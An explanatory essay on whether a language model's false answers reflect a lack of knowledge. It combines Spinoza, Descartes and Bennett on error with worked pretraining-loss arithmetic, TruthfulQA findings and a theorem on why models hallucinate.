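# Whether a language model's mistakes are a lack of knowledge, and what its training on errors shows

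## When a mistake is a lack of knowledge

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and many people now ask them questions they used to ask a search engine or a colleague.

Some of a language model's answers are false, but written as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers often call such an answer a hallucination. A plainer word is "mistake", which here means a false answer that the model presents as correct, not one it writes as fiction or at the user's request. People usually explain a mistake by saying that the model didn't know any better. This treats error as a lack of knowledge, an old and disputed idea in philosophy.

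Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Sydney. Another user asks for the birthday of a school caretaker, and it answers 14 March. Both answers are wrong and are worded with equal confidence, but they may be wrong for different reasons. The correct answer to the first question, Canberra, appears in many public documents. The caretaker was born in October, but the date has never appeared in print or online, so it could not have been in the model's training data.

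A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into probabilities for the next token. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that is because weights that make "Canberra" likely in the right places predict the text better, not because someone entered the fact.

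Pretraining produces a program that continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by further adjusting its weights using example answers, people's ratings of answers, and automatic checks. During this stage, a model can also learn to abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The program computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a user objects that Australia's capital is Canberra, the objection becomes part of that conversation and affects the predictions that follow, but the weights don't change, so the next user gets the same model. A search tool can also add new text to the conversation without changing the weights.

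### The stone and the blind man

Neither a stone nor a blind man can see, but we say only of the man that something is missing. Spinoza used this example in *Letter 34 (21) Spinoza to Blyenbergh*, written in January 1665, to explain two terms of the philosophical schools, negation and privation, or more plainly, absence and lack. A lack of knowledge is the absence of knowledge that a thing could and should have had.

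Spinoza himself was sceptical about lacks. We call a blind man deprived of sight, he wrote, because we picture him seeing, or compare him with other people or with himself before he went blind. If we leave out the comparison and consider only what the causes at work in the world have made of him, sight belongs to him at that moment no more than it belongs to a stone. On this view, a privation is a way of thinking that arises when we compare things, and is not something in the blind man.

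A language model can be compared with a person who learned the capitals at school, a rival model, last year's version of itself, or the same model given a differently worded question. Each comparison gives a different list of what the model lacks. The choice of comparison need not be arbitrary. It makes more sense to compare a blind man with other people than with an eagle, because he has eyes, or had them, and people in general see with theirs. But anyone who claims that a model lacks some piece of knowledge has to explain the comparison behind the claim, and Spinoza is right that it can't be found in the model alone.

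### Descartes on judging too soon

In the fourth part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes asks why he makes mistakes. God made him and is no deceiver, so the power of judgement that God gave him should never lead him wrong if he uses it properly. Yet he goes wrong all the time. He first suggests that he is a finite being, somewhere between God and nothingness, whose limited power of telling truth from falsehood will sometimes fail. He soon finds this unsatisfactory, because error is a lack of knowledge that he apparently ought to have, not just any lack of knowledge. A gloss added in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, Descartes (2004), *Meditations on First Philosophy*, explains that nothing is wrong with pebbles and glaciers, which have no knowledge, or with a person who cannot multiply two 30-digit primes in his head.

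Descartes explains error by dividing judgment between two powers, the understanding and the will. The understanding presents ideas but affirms nothing, so strictly speaking it contains no error. There may be countless things of which he has no idea, but he is not deprived of those ideas, since nothing shows that God ought to have supplied them. The will affirms or denies, and because it has no limits, he can assent even to things he does not understand. Error arises when he does so. For example, he sees clearly that he exists, since he is asking whether he does, and this clearness strongly inclines him to assent. But he sees nothing decisive either way on whether the mind is something bodily, so he is free to abstain, and if he abstains he acts rightly and is not deceived.

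Early in the Meditation, Descartes treats error as a lack of knowledge, but by the end he treats it as a lack of the proper use of the will. He places this privation in the act of judging and expressly not in the faculty itself. So a person who affirms something unclear and reaches the truth by chance is still at fault.

On Descartes's account, the model's fault lies in answering "14 March", not in having no record of the caretaker's birthday. He would say the same if the date happened to be right, as a blind guess at day and month would be about once in 365 tries. The Sydney answer is harder to classify. If the weights held nothing clear about the Australian capital, the model again assented too soon. If they did hold Canberra, the answer went against something already there. Descartes's account doesn't easily explain that, because he thinks the will is strongly inclined to accept what the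 understanding sees clearly.

Descartes also names two ways God could have kept him from error while leaving him free and finite. God could have given him a clear understanding of everything he would ever have to decide about, or fixed in his memory a resolution never to judge without one. Developers can do something similar by widening the range of questions a model can answer and training it to abstain from the rest. But a model that answered only when it was certain would be nearly useless. Spinoza made a similar point about people in a letter to Blyenbergh, writing that if we could never extend our will beyond our very limited understanding, we could not even eat a crust of bread or take a step, since all things are uncertain.

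### Spinoza on the distance of the sun

Spinoza agreed with Descartes that error involves a lack, but rejected most of the rest of his account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022), he denied that we have a will, separate from our ideas, that judges them. He held that having an idea of a thing already involves affirming it. A child who imagines a winged horse, and has no other idea that rules it out, believes the horse is there. An adult can imagine the same horse without believing in it, because the adult also has ideas that rule it out, such as an idea of how heavy horses' bones are. Descartes would say the adult withholds assent, while Spinoza explains the disbelief as one idea counteracting another.

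In proposition 35 of part II of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that falsity consists in the lack of knowledge that inadequate ideas involve. An inadequate idea is a partial one, like a conclusion without its premises. His best-known example is the sun, which looks to us as if it were a few hundred feet away. This appearance is a real effect of the sun on our bodies, and nothing in it is false. We fall into error because we don't know how far away the sun is or why it looks so near. Learning the true distance corrects the error but doesn't change how the sun looks. Spinoza explains the belief in free will the same way, saying that people are aware of their actions but ignorant of the causes. He also distinguishes falsity from total ignorance, so someone who has never seen or heard of the sun makes no error about its distance.

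Descartes also used the example of the sun. In the Third Meditation, he finds that he has two ideas of it. One comes from the senses and presents the sun as small, while the other comes from astronomical reasoning and presents it as many times larger than the earth. He places the mistake in the judgement that the first idea resembles the sun itself. Spinoza thinks no separate judgement is needed, since a person who has only the first idea is already misled by it.

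Spinoza's account of how partial ideas are connected closely resembles prediction from text. A soldier who sees hoofprints in the sand thinks of a horse, then of a rider, then of war, while a farmer goes from the horse to a plough and a field. Each follows the order in which he is used to meeting these things, which reflects his own history more than it reflects horses. A model trained on very many passages in which "Sydney" appears near "Australia" may name Sydney as the capital for a similar reason. On Spinoza's view, the association itself isn't false, since Sydney is in Australia and is its most famous city. The answer is wrong because nothing prevented the association from producing it.

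When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the idea that would correct the mistake may be missing or only too weak. Spinoza needs to explain why one of two conflicting ideas prevails. Contradiction alone can't explain this, because each idea contradicts the other, so his commentators usually appeal to the greater causal power of the winning idea. If the model's weights encode that Canberra is the capital and it still answers Sydney, the mistake is due less to missing knowledge than to knowledge that is too weak to determine the answer.

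### Bennett's objection

Bennett (1986), in *Spinoza on Error*, says it is profoundly wrong to view error as a kind of ignorance, and asks how a philosopher as good as Spinoza came to hold that view. Spinoza thought that every mental item has exactly one bodily counterpart, which he called the object of the idea, and that a true idea is one that agrees with its object. On this account, every idea agrees with its object, so every idea is true and error cannot be a false idea.

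Bennett points out that the sun example does not fit this argument, because the child who thinks the sun is near is wrong about the sun, not about a state of the child's own brain. Spinoza has a second account of what ideas are about, on which an idea is about an outside thing because that thing acted on the body. This account has the same problem, because a keyboard that is not on the desk cannot act on anyone's brain, so nobody could falsely believe that there is a keyboard on the desk. The one exception Bennett finds is an idea that becomes false because the thing changed after acting on the body. This exception has some importance for language models, because their weights stop changing when training ends. A model trained before an election will go on naming the previous president. But neither Sydney nor the caretaker's invented birthday is false in that way, because neither was ever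 true.

Behind all this Bennett sees a question he admires, which is how anything in a mind can be false when the mind is part of nature, as real as a pebble. His own answer is functionalist. To believe something is, roughly, to be in a state that disposes one to act in certain ways, given what one perceives and wants. The belief can be false because the state need not be caused by the very fact believed. Its cause need only be similar in some way to situations in which the belief would be true. The account has to include wants, because the belief that a glass holds poison keeps most people from drinking but may lead a suicidal person to drink. It therefore applies to a language model only if something in the model plays the part of wanting, which is one reason philosophers disagree on whether such models believe anything.

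A mistaken belief involves more than a lack of knowledge. Suppose one person has never thought about what Australia's capital is, and another is sure that it is Sydney. Neither knows that it is Canberra. But if both have to deliver a petition to the national parliament, the first will look up the address and the second will buy a ticket to Sydney. Since both lack the same knowledge, that lack can't explain why only the second buys the ticket. When they learn the truth, both gain a fact, but the second also has to give up a belief.

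Spinoza has a partial reply, since he never said that error was only an absence. He accepts that there is something positive in the person who errs, such as seeing the sun as near, and denies only that this positive thing is what is false. The reply seems fair for appearances, because an astronomer and a child both see the sun as near, but only the child is wrong about it. It is much weaker for beliefs. Someone who learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't remain convinced that Sydney is, whereas the astronomer still sees the sun as near. Bennett is therefore right about convictions, though Spinoza has a good account of appearances and associations. Neither philosopher can settle whether the "Sydney" in a model's weights is more like a conviction or an association, because that is a question about models.

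Even if false belief is not a kind of ignorance, someone who believes a falsehood still does not know the truth it contradicts. But a wrong answer may not express what the speaker believes. A tired Australian may say that the capital of Australia is Sydney while knowing that it is Canberra.

### Two views of ignorance

Philosophers have lately argued over what ignorance is, without much attention to error. Pierre Le Morvan, in *Why the Standard View of Ignorance Prevails* (2013), defends the Standard View, which most people take for granted, that to be ignorant of something is not to know it. Rik Peels argues for the New View, on which ignorance is the lack of true belief. The views differ only when a true belief falls short of knowledge. Suppose someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly believes that it is noon. Most philosophers would say he does not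 know the time. He is therefore ignorant of it on the Standard View, but not on the New View, since his belief is true.

According to Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020), the Standard View and the New View also differ on false propositions. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it is not, so on the Standard View everybody is ignorant that Sydney is the capital. Defenders of the New View do not count this as ignorance.

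Both views count the person who confidently believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia as ignorant, because he neither knows nor believes that it is Canberra. The views differ on beliefs that are true only by luck. If the model's date for the caretaker had happened to be correct, and if a model can believe its own answers, the New View would not count the model as ignorant of the date. The Standard View would, and on this point it agrees with Descartes.

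Kubyshkina and Petrolo also observe that both views define ignorance by an absence. Taken literally, both imply that a stone is ignorant of the capital of Australia. Duncan Pritchard holds in *Ignorance and inquiry* that both views are incomplete, because ignorance involves an intellectual failing of inquiry as well as the absence of something worth having. *In Defence of the Normative Account of Ignorance* (2022) gives a further argument for his position that ignorance is a lack that comes from improper inquiry. Peels's classification is more detailed than his definition suggests. According to the reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes six varieties of ignorance, ranks some as deeper than others, and also mentions ignorance that one should not have had, a category that only his rivals accept.

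Pritchard's proposal distinguishes the two false answers, which the older definitions treat alike. Almost any search of the public record would have turned up Canberra, but even a proper one would not have turned up the caretaker's birthday. The proposal doesn't fit a language model well, though, because a model that answers from its weights alone conducts no inquiry. The people who chose the training text did something like inquiring, as does the user who asks the question, so any failing of inquiry behind "Sydney" may have been theirs.

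### When knowledge is due from a model

These cases give two conditions for a lack of knowledge: the thing could have had the knowledge, and it could fairly be expected to have it. A stone meets neither condition. A person with a good memory could memorize the telephone directory but is not at fault for not doing so, so their not knowing it is only an absence of knowledge. The second condition can also hold without the first. Travellers may fairly expect a road map to show every bridge, but a map printed last year cannot show a bridge that opened this morning.

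Whether a model "could have had" a piece of knowledge depends on what is held fixed. If the finished weights are held fixed, a model without Canberra could no more have produced it from knowledge than the blind man could have seen, which is Spinoza's point about the stone. If only the model's design and the text available to its developers are held fixed, the model could easily have learned Canberra but not the birthday. If any text is allowed, it could have learned even the birthday, since someone could have written it down. The second reading seems the most useful, because it matches the choices people actually had when they made the model. Some cases remain unclear under this reading, because it is hard to say in advance whether a model of a given size could have retained an obscure fact that occurs once in the training text.

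Why a model should be expected to know something is more contentious. One possible reason is its purpose. An assistant sold to answer questions should contain the capitals of countries, just as an atlas should. But the purpose of pretraining alone is to predict text, and a model that continues a confused student's essay by naming Sydney as Australia's capital may be doing exactly that. The expectation that its answers be true comes from how people use the finished product.

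The training text is another possible standard for what a model should know. If a fact appears there thousands of times, we can reasonably expect the model to know it, and its absence suggests that something went wrong. But appearing in the text seems to show what a model could know more than what it should know. The text may also include a private telephone number, which nobody is entitled to get from the model. What companies tell users matters too. Users can expect more from an assistant advertised as a medical reference than from one that comes with a plain warning about errors. How much such a warning excuses is debatable. It may oblige users to check the answers, but it hardly makes it acceptable for a general assistant to get Australia's capital wrong.

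Descartes held that God owed him nothing, so he had no complaint about the narrowness of his understanding. A developer presumably owes the model no knowledge either. The cases differ because the developer may owe some knowledge to the people who rely on the model's answers, and if so, what the model doesn't know counts as a lack by their standard. Whether a false answer could ever be wrong by the model's own standard is a harder question, which these three candidates don't answer.

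### Four sources of a false answer

Engineers also tend to attribute mistakes to something missing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They write that mistakes "happen due to a lack of capabilities or information", and a large part of their remedy is to make systems more capable. In one of their examples, an AI system failed to recognise a joke and seriously advised adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. In another, a medical system misses key information because doctors passed it on by word of mouth and the system sees only the digital records.

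In the paper, a "mistake" is a harmful output whose harm the system did not know about. "Know" is very broad here and covers any factor present in the system or its training process, even one that the model cannot put into words and that researchers could detect only by examining its internal activity. Cases in which the system knew count as misalignment. The remaining cases are bound to look like missing capability or information because the definition excludes the alternatives, so that sentence is not a finding about false answers in general. Taken literally, the definitions would also class a harmful falsehood that the model learned from faulty training data as misalignment.

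Someone who sees only the word "Sydney" or the date 14 March cannot tell which of at least four things produced it.

1. The weights hold nothing on the point. This is the caretaker's case, and it is an absence. It becomes a lack only where the knowledge was within reach and due, as it would have been had the question concerned Canberra.

2. The weights hold a falsehood. The training text may have contained the error often enough for the model to take it up, or the model may have formed it from associations that were harmless one by one. Bennett's objection applies with most force here, because adding the truth may not be enough if the falsehood stays in place.

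3. The weights hold the truth, and this particular question does not bring it out. Another wording might. Whether one should then say that the model knew the answer depends on whether storage is enough for knowledge. The tired Australian suggests that it can be, at least in people, who usually correct themselves a moment later.

4. The model produces a guess where it could have abstained. This is Descartes's diagnosis, and it can be true together with any of the others: the weights hold no birthday for the caretaker, and the model gives a date anyway. More facts about caretakers would remove this one error. The next question about a private person would bring another, unless the model also became readier to answer "I don't know".

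## How training corrects a wrong prediction

Pretraining mostly determines whether a model's weights hold the truth about Australia's capital, a falsehood or nothing at all. During pretraining, a computer repeats one operation, just a few lines of arithmetic, an enormous number of times.

### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The program takes the first five words as input and uses the weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, but this example uses three. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Say it gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1.

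The next token in the text is Canberra. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The model gave it 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61. The loss is zero only if the probability is 1. The loss does not depend on how the model divided the remaining 0.7 between Sydney and Melbourne.

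The training procedure then works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each score rose slightly. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives it in a few steps. If z stands for a token's score, then

loss = −z(Canberra) + ln(e^z(Sydney) + e^z(Canberra) + e^z(Melbourne)).

Raising any token's score increases the logarithm at a rate equal to that token's probability. Raising Canberra's score also decreases the first term at a rate of 1. The gradient on the three scores is therefore (0.6, 0.3 − 1, 0.1), or (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a step of size 1 subtracts 0.6 from Sydney's score, adds 0.7 to Canberra's and subtracts 0.1 from Melbourne's. The probabilities become about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.53.

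Sydney's score drops further than Melbourne's only because Sydney had the higher probability. The step contains no information that Sydney is false. Pretraining raises the probability of the token that appeared in the text, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, and the probabilities of the other tokens fall because all the probabilities have to sum to 1. With a full vocabulary, true continuations become less probable too. The sentence could have continued with "a planned city", and the step lowers the probability of "a" along with that of "Sydney".

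The example adjusts the scores directly, but a real model computes its scores from the weights each time instead of storing them. The procedure therefore works backwards through the program to find how much each weight affected each score, then changes every weight a little. It takes far smaller steps than the example does and averages over a batch of many passages.

The same weights produce the scores for every input, so a training step on one sentence also changes the model's predictions for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about assistants that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for this effect from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. Roughly, the effect on a second prompt is the gradient from the first, multiplied by the step size and by a measure of how similarly the two prompts' scores depend on the weights. A step on "The capital of Australia is" may therefore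 make Canberra more probable both after "Australia's seat of government is", where it is right, and after "The largest city in Australia is", where it is wrong.

### Error as distance from the text

Now suppose the passage comes from a confused student's essay, and the next token is Sydney. The loss is only 0.51, because the model had already given Sydney a probability of 0.6. The gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and a step of the same size raises Sydney to 0.74 and lowers Canberra to 0.18. The loss, which is the only measure pretraining uses, falls to 0.30 even though the model is now less likely to predict the correct answer, Canberra.

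When passages disagree, the training updates balance when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If eight passages in ten continue with Canberra and two with Sydney, the lowest possible average loss is 0.50, which a model reaches by giving Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.93, so training would lower that probability even though Canberra is correct. Real passages seldom begin identically, though, and a good predictor can use the differences. It can give Sydney a high probability after a page of geography mistakes and a very low one in an atlas.

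*Loss* (Campolo, 2025) compares machine learning's statistical idea of error with an older one from astronomy. When an astronomer measured a star's position several times, the results differed, and the error of each was its distance from the true position, which nobody knew. Astronomers once chose the measurement they trusted most. From the late sixteenth century they began to average their measurements instead, and around 1800 the mathematicians Legendre, Gauss and Laplace worked out when and why averaging and related methods give the most probable value. In their account, errors follow a bell-shaped curve around the true value, so they tend to cancel out when there are enough measurements.

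Machine learning took its idea of error partly from engineering and behaviourist psychology. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, later redefined error as the difference between the "obtained" and the "desired" response. He also sketched a way of passing corrections back from the network's output towards its input. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that a version of this, backpropagation, worked on a wide range of tasks in networks with intermediate layers. The theorist Vladimir Vapnik described a learning machine as imitating a "supervisor", with the loss measuring how far its responses differ from the supervisor's. In this tradition, the right response is known from the start, and training changes the machine to minimise the error.

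Campolo argues that this replaced a problem of uncertainty with a norm, because someone has to decide which response is desired. In pretraining, developers choose which documents to include, but hardly anyone decides which token is desired at each point, since it is whatever the writer put next. In a shorter essay, *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo describes the error behind a chatbot's text as the difference between "the correct and incorrect element in a sequence of words". "Correct" there can only mean that the word appeared in the text. An astronomer can never calculate the true error of a measurement, because the star's real position is unknown. A language model's loss can be calculated exactly, but only because the prediction is compared with the text and not with Australia's actual capital.

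### Falsehoods learned by imitation

Averaging measurements from many telescopes reduces errors that scatter around the truth, but not an error that all the telescopes share. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found something similar in small language models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

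A model can seem to prefer the right answer when it is only copying the frequencies in its training text. Suppose half the text gives the right answer and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies will give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so the right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. By that measure, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

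When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution in 59% of pairs, while smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size preferred the correct solution in only 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion weights, showed the same contrast, with roughly 55% against random errors and 50% against the false rule. Frequency had a large effect, and when the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. One false rule of a different design was an exception because it did worse against the correct solutions, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

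An earlier version of the paper claimed that training favours truth because true solutions are easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the claim after his control experiments failed to support it. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. Even so, his result suggests how a model can give mostly true answers with little or no preference for truth. People who are right about a capital all write the same name, while people who are wrong may write several. Sydney is a hard case because so many people make the same mistake of naming it as Australia's capital.

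If training favours whatever many people write, a model that predicts text better should repeat popular misconceptions more often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) set out to test this in *TruthfulQA*. They distinguished two kinds of false answer. The first occurs when a model has not learned a task well enough. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough to multiply 1,241 by 123, and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training should reduce these errors. The second kind, which they called imitative falsehoods, consists of false answers that are probable continuations of the training text, so better training should make them more common.

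TruthfulQA tests language models on 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely. The researchers tested a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access who answered a sample of 250. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

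The scoring partly favours small models, because it counts "No comment" and irrelevant truths, like the one about the glass, as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they only had to assign probabilities to ready-made answers. The same trend appeared in a family of models that played no part in choosing the questions, so it probably wasn't caused by selecting questions that GPT-3 failed. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference. These results are good evidence that many of the false answers came from imitation and not from odd phrasing.

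The trend with size did not last. Within a year, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on the test, against 29.5% for its predecessor Gopher, and concluded that better modelling of the training text alone could bring large improvements. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 post by the team behind the test, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. Scores seem to rise with size even for base models, which have had no post-training, though the team is unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers.

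One possible explanation is that better predictors are also better at recognising what kind of text they are continuing. The original test put each question after a few trivia questions with answers. The most probable continuation of an accurate quiz is another accurate answer, even on a subject that most people get wrong. A model that recognised the quiz as accurate would therefore give true answers by imitating it.

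Post-training matters too. The same post reports that base models score well below chat models that do equally well on standard tests of capability. If two models know about the same amount and one gives more false answers, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Developers may have used questions like these in post-training, however, which would weaken the comparison. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team then introduced a two-choice version, but according to *Judging by the cover*, surface features such as negations and answer length still help to separate its true answers from its false ones.

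### Correction without an assertion

During training, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words in a text someone else wrote. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.3 and 0.1 to two other words, and the text continues with "Canberra". The model has not answered a question or chosen a word, though it is natural to say that it was wrong and that training corrected it. It then moves on to the next position with "Canberra" already in place, a procedure engineers call teacher forcing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the gradient in such training as an arrow from the model's prediction to the supplied token.

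The model does not present anything as an answer during pretraining, so there are no mistakes to correct. Descartes would have found no error either, because assigning probabilities to two cities does not amount to affirming one of them. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has not claimed that it will stay dry.

Training also adjusts the weights when the prediction is good. If the model already gives Canberra a probability of 0.99, the gradient on Canberra's score is −0.01, and the step raises that score slightly. So a weight change at some point in the text doesn't imply that the model got anything wrong there. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, is different because it scores answers that the model itself produced.

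### Loss that no learning can remove

Some loss remains even for a perfect predictor. Suppose the sentence "I tossed a coin and it came up" continues equally often with "heads" and "tails". The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever word follows. Training still corrects the model on each passage, even though the model has nothing left to learn about the coin. The gradient pushes the score of the word in the text up by 0.5 and the score of the other word down by 0.5, and over many passages these pushes cancel.

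Suppose a second model gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2. Its average loss is 0.92, of which 0.69 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.22 from the model's mistaken probabilities (figures are rounded). In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide the loss on any text in the same way. The irreducible part is the average loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, and the reducible part is the gap between those probabilities and the model's. For a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things actually happen, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpret the reducible part as information in the preceding text that the model fails to use. This is the closest thing in pretraining to a lack of knowledge, although the missing knowledge is about how the text continues.

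Much irreducible loss comes from choices the writer is free to make, such as "car" or "vehicle", or which of a hundred names to give a character. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss of recent web text at about 0.32 per byte, with a range of 0.26 to 0.33. A byte of English is usually one character, and a token is four or five characters, so this is very roughly 1.0 to 1.7 per token. The loss on Canberra in the worked example was 1.20, about what a perfect predictor would average per token on ordinary text, so that number alone can't show whether the model was missing anything.

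If separately trained models give different probabilities for the next token, they can't all be right, so some of their loss must be reducible. But agreement is only weak evidence that their probabilities are true, because the models may all have failed to learn the same thing. Good calibration is weak evidence too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it always predicted each token at its overall frequency in the language, without using the passage at all.

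The floor also depends on how much of the text the predictor can see. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helps. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with four language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages the loss was still falling at the longest contexts, while on poems it seemed to level off. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost certain. The coin toss is unpredictable from its own sentence, but if the first paragraph of a story reports that the coin came up tails, a model that has read it should have a loss well below 0.69 when it predicts the same result in the last paragraph.

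Nothing in the model's context reveals the caretaker's birthday. If a new document stated the date, a model with no information about it would predict best by spreading its probability roughly evenly over the days of the year. Its loss would be about ln 365, or 5.9, nearly five times the loss on Canberra. This prediction would be faultless, even though it gives 14 March about the same probability as the true date. A false answer appears only when someone asks for the birthday and the program picks a day.

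## Why well-trained models still give false answers

A model that has to guess the caretaker's birthday will almost always name the wrong day. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this observation to prove a theorem about how often a model must produce falsehoods after pretraining. They also argued that many of these falsehoods survive post-training because developers grade models as schools grade exams, giving no credit for a blank answer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

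### Generating text and judging it

The theorem concerns a set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts (V) and errors (E). |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each group. The model gives every text a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to errors. This is how often it would produce an error if it generated text from those probabilities. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors.

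Now imagine a quiz in which each item is a text and the task is to tell whether it is valid. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this quiz without further training. It counts as answering "valid" when it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

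err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the total that the source of the training text gives to them.

The proof has two cases, since the model can either accept an error or reject a valid text. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the second case, suppose the valid texts the model rejects make up a share q of the training source. They add q/2 to err_iiv. The model's total probability for all texts below the cutoff is within δ of q. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. At least q − δ − |V|/|E| therefore falls on errors. Adding the two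 cases gives the bound.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 10% of the quiz wrong, that |V|/|E| is 0.0055 and that δ is 0.01. Then err is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01, or about 0.18, so at least 18% of what the model generates is false. The figure of 0.0055 is roughly 2/364, the ratio for a question about one person's birthday, which has two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. A second version of the theorem covers such questions.

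The caretaker's case shows how tight the bound can be. If a model always names a date and treats all 365 days as equally likely, each date has a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the quiz wrong. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 0.0055, or 99.5%. The model's actual rate of false answers is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

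Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too little probability overall, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, and gradient descent usually finds improvements that simple. But a small δ, like good calibration in general, is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Post-training can undo calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

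### Facts seen once

A birdwatcher finds that 20 of her last 100 sightings were of species she has recorded only once. Alan Turing worked out that this share estimates the chance that her next sighting will be of a species she has never recorded, so that chance is about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any pattern in the text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* was published as an example. A model has to read that it was 1977, because no rule determines the year. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions, asked as often as the text raises them, will be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated model should therefore answer at least 20% of birthday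 questions falsely.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, depends on N, the number of training examples. For a billion examples it is about 0.5 percentage points, which hardly matters. For 10,000 examples it is about 90 percentage points, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

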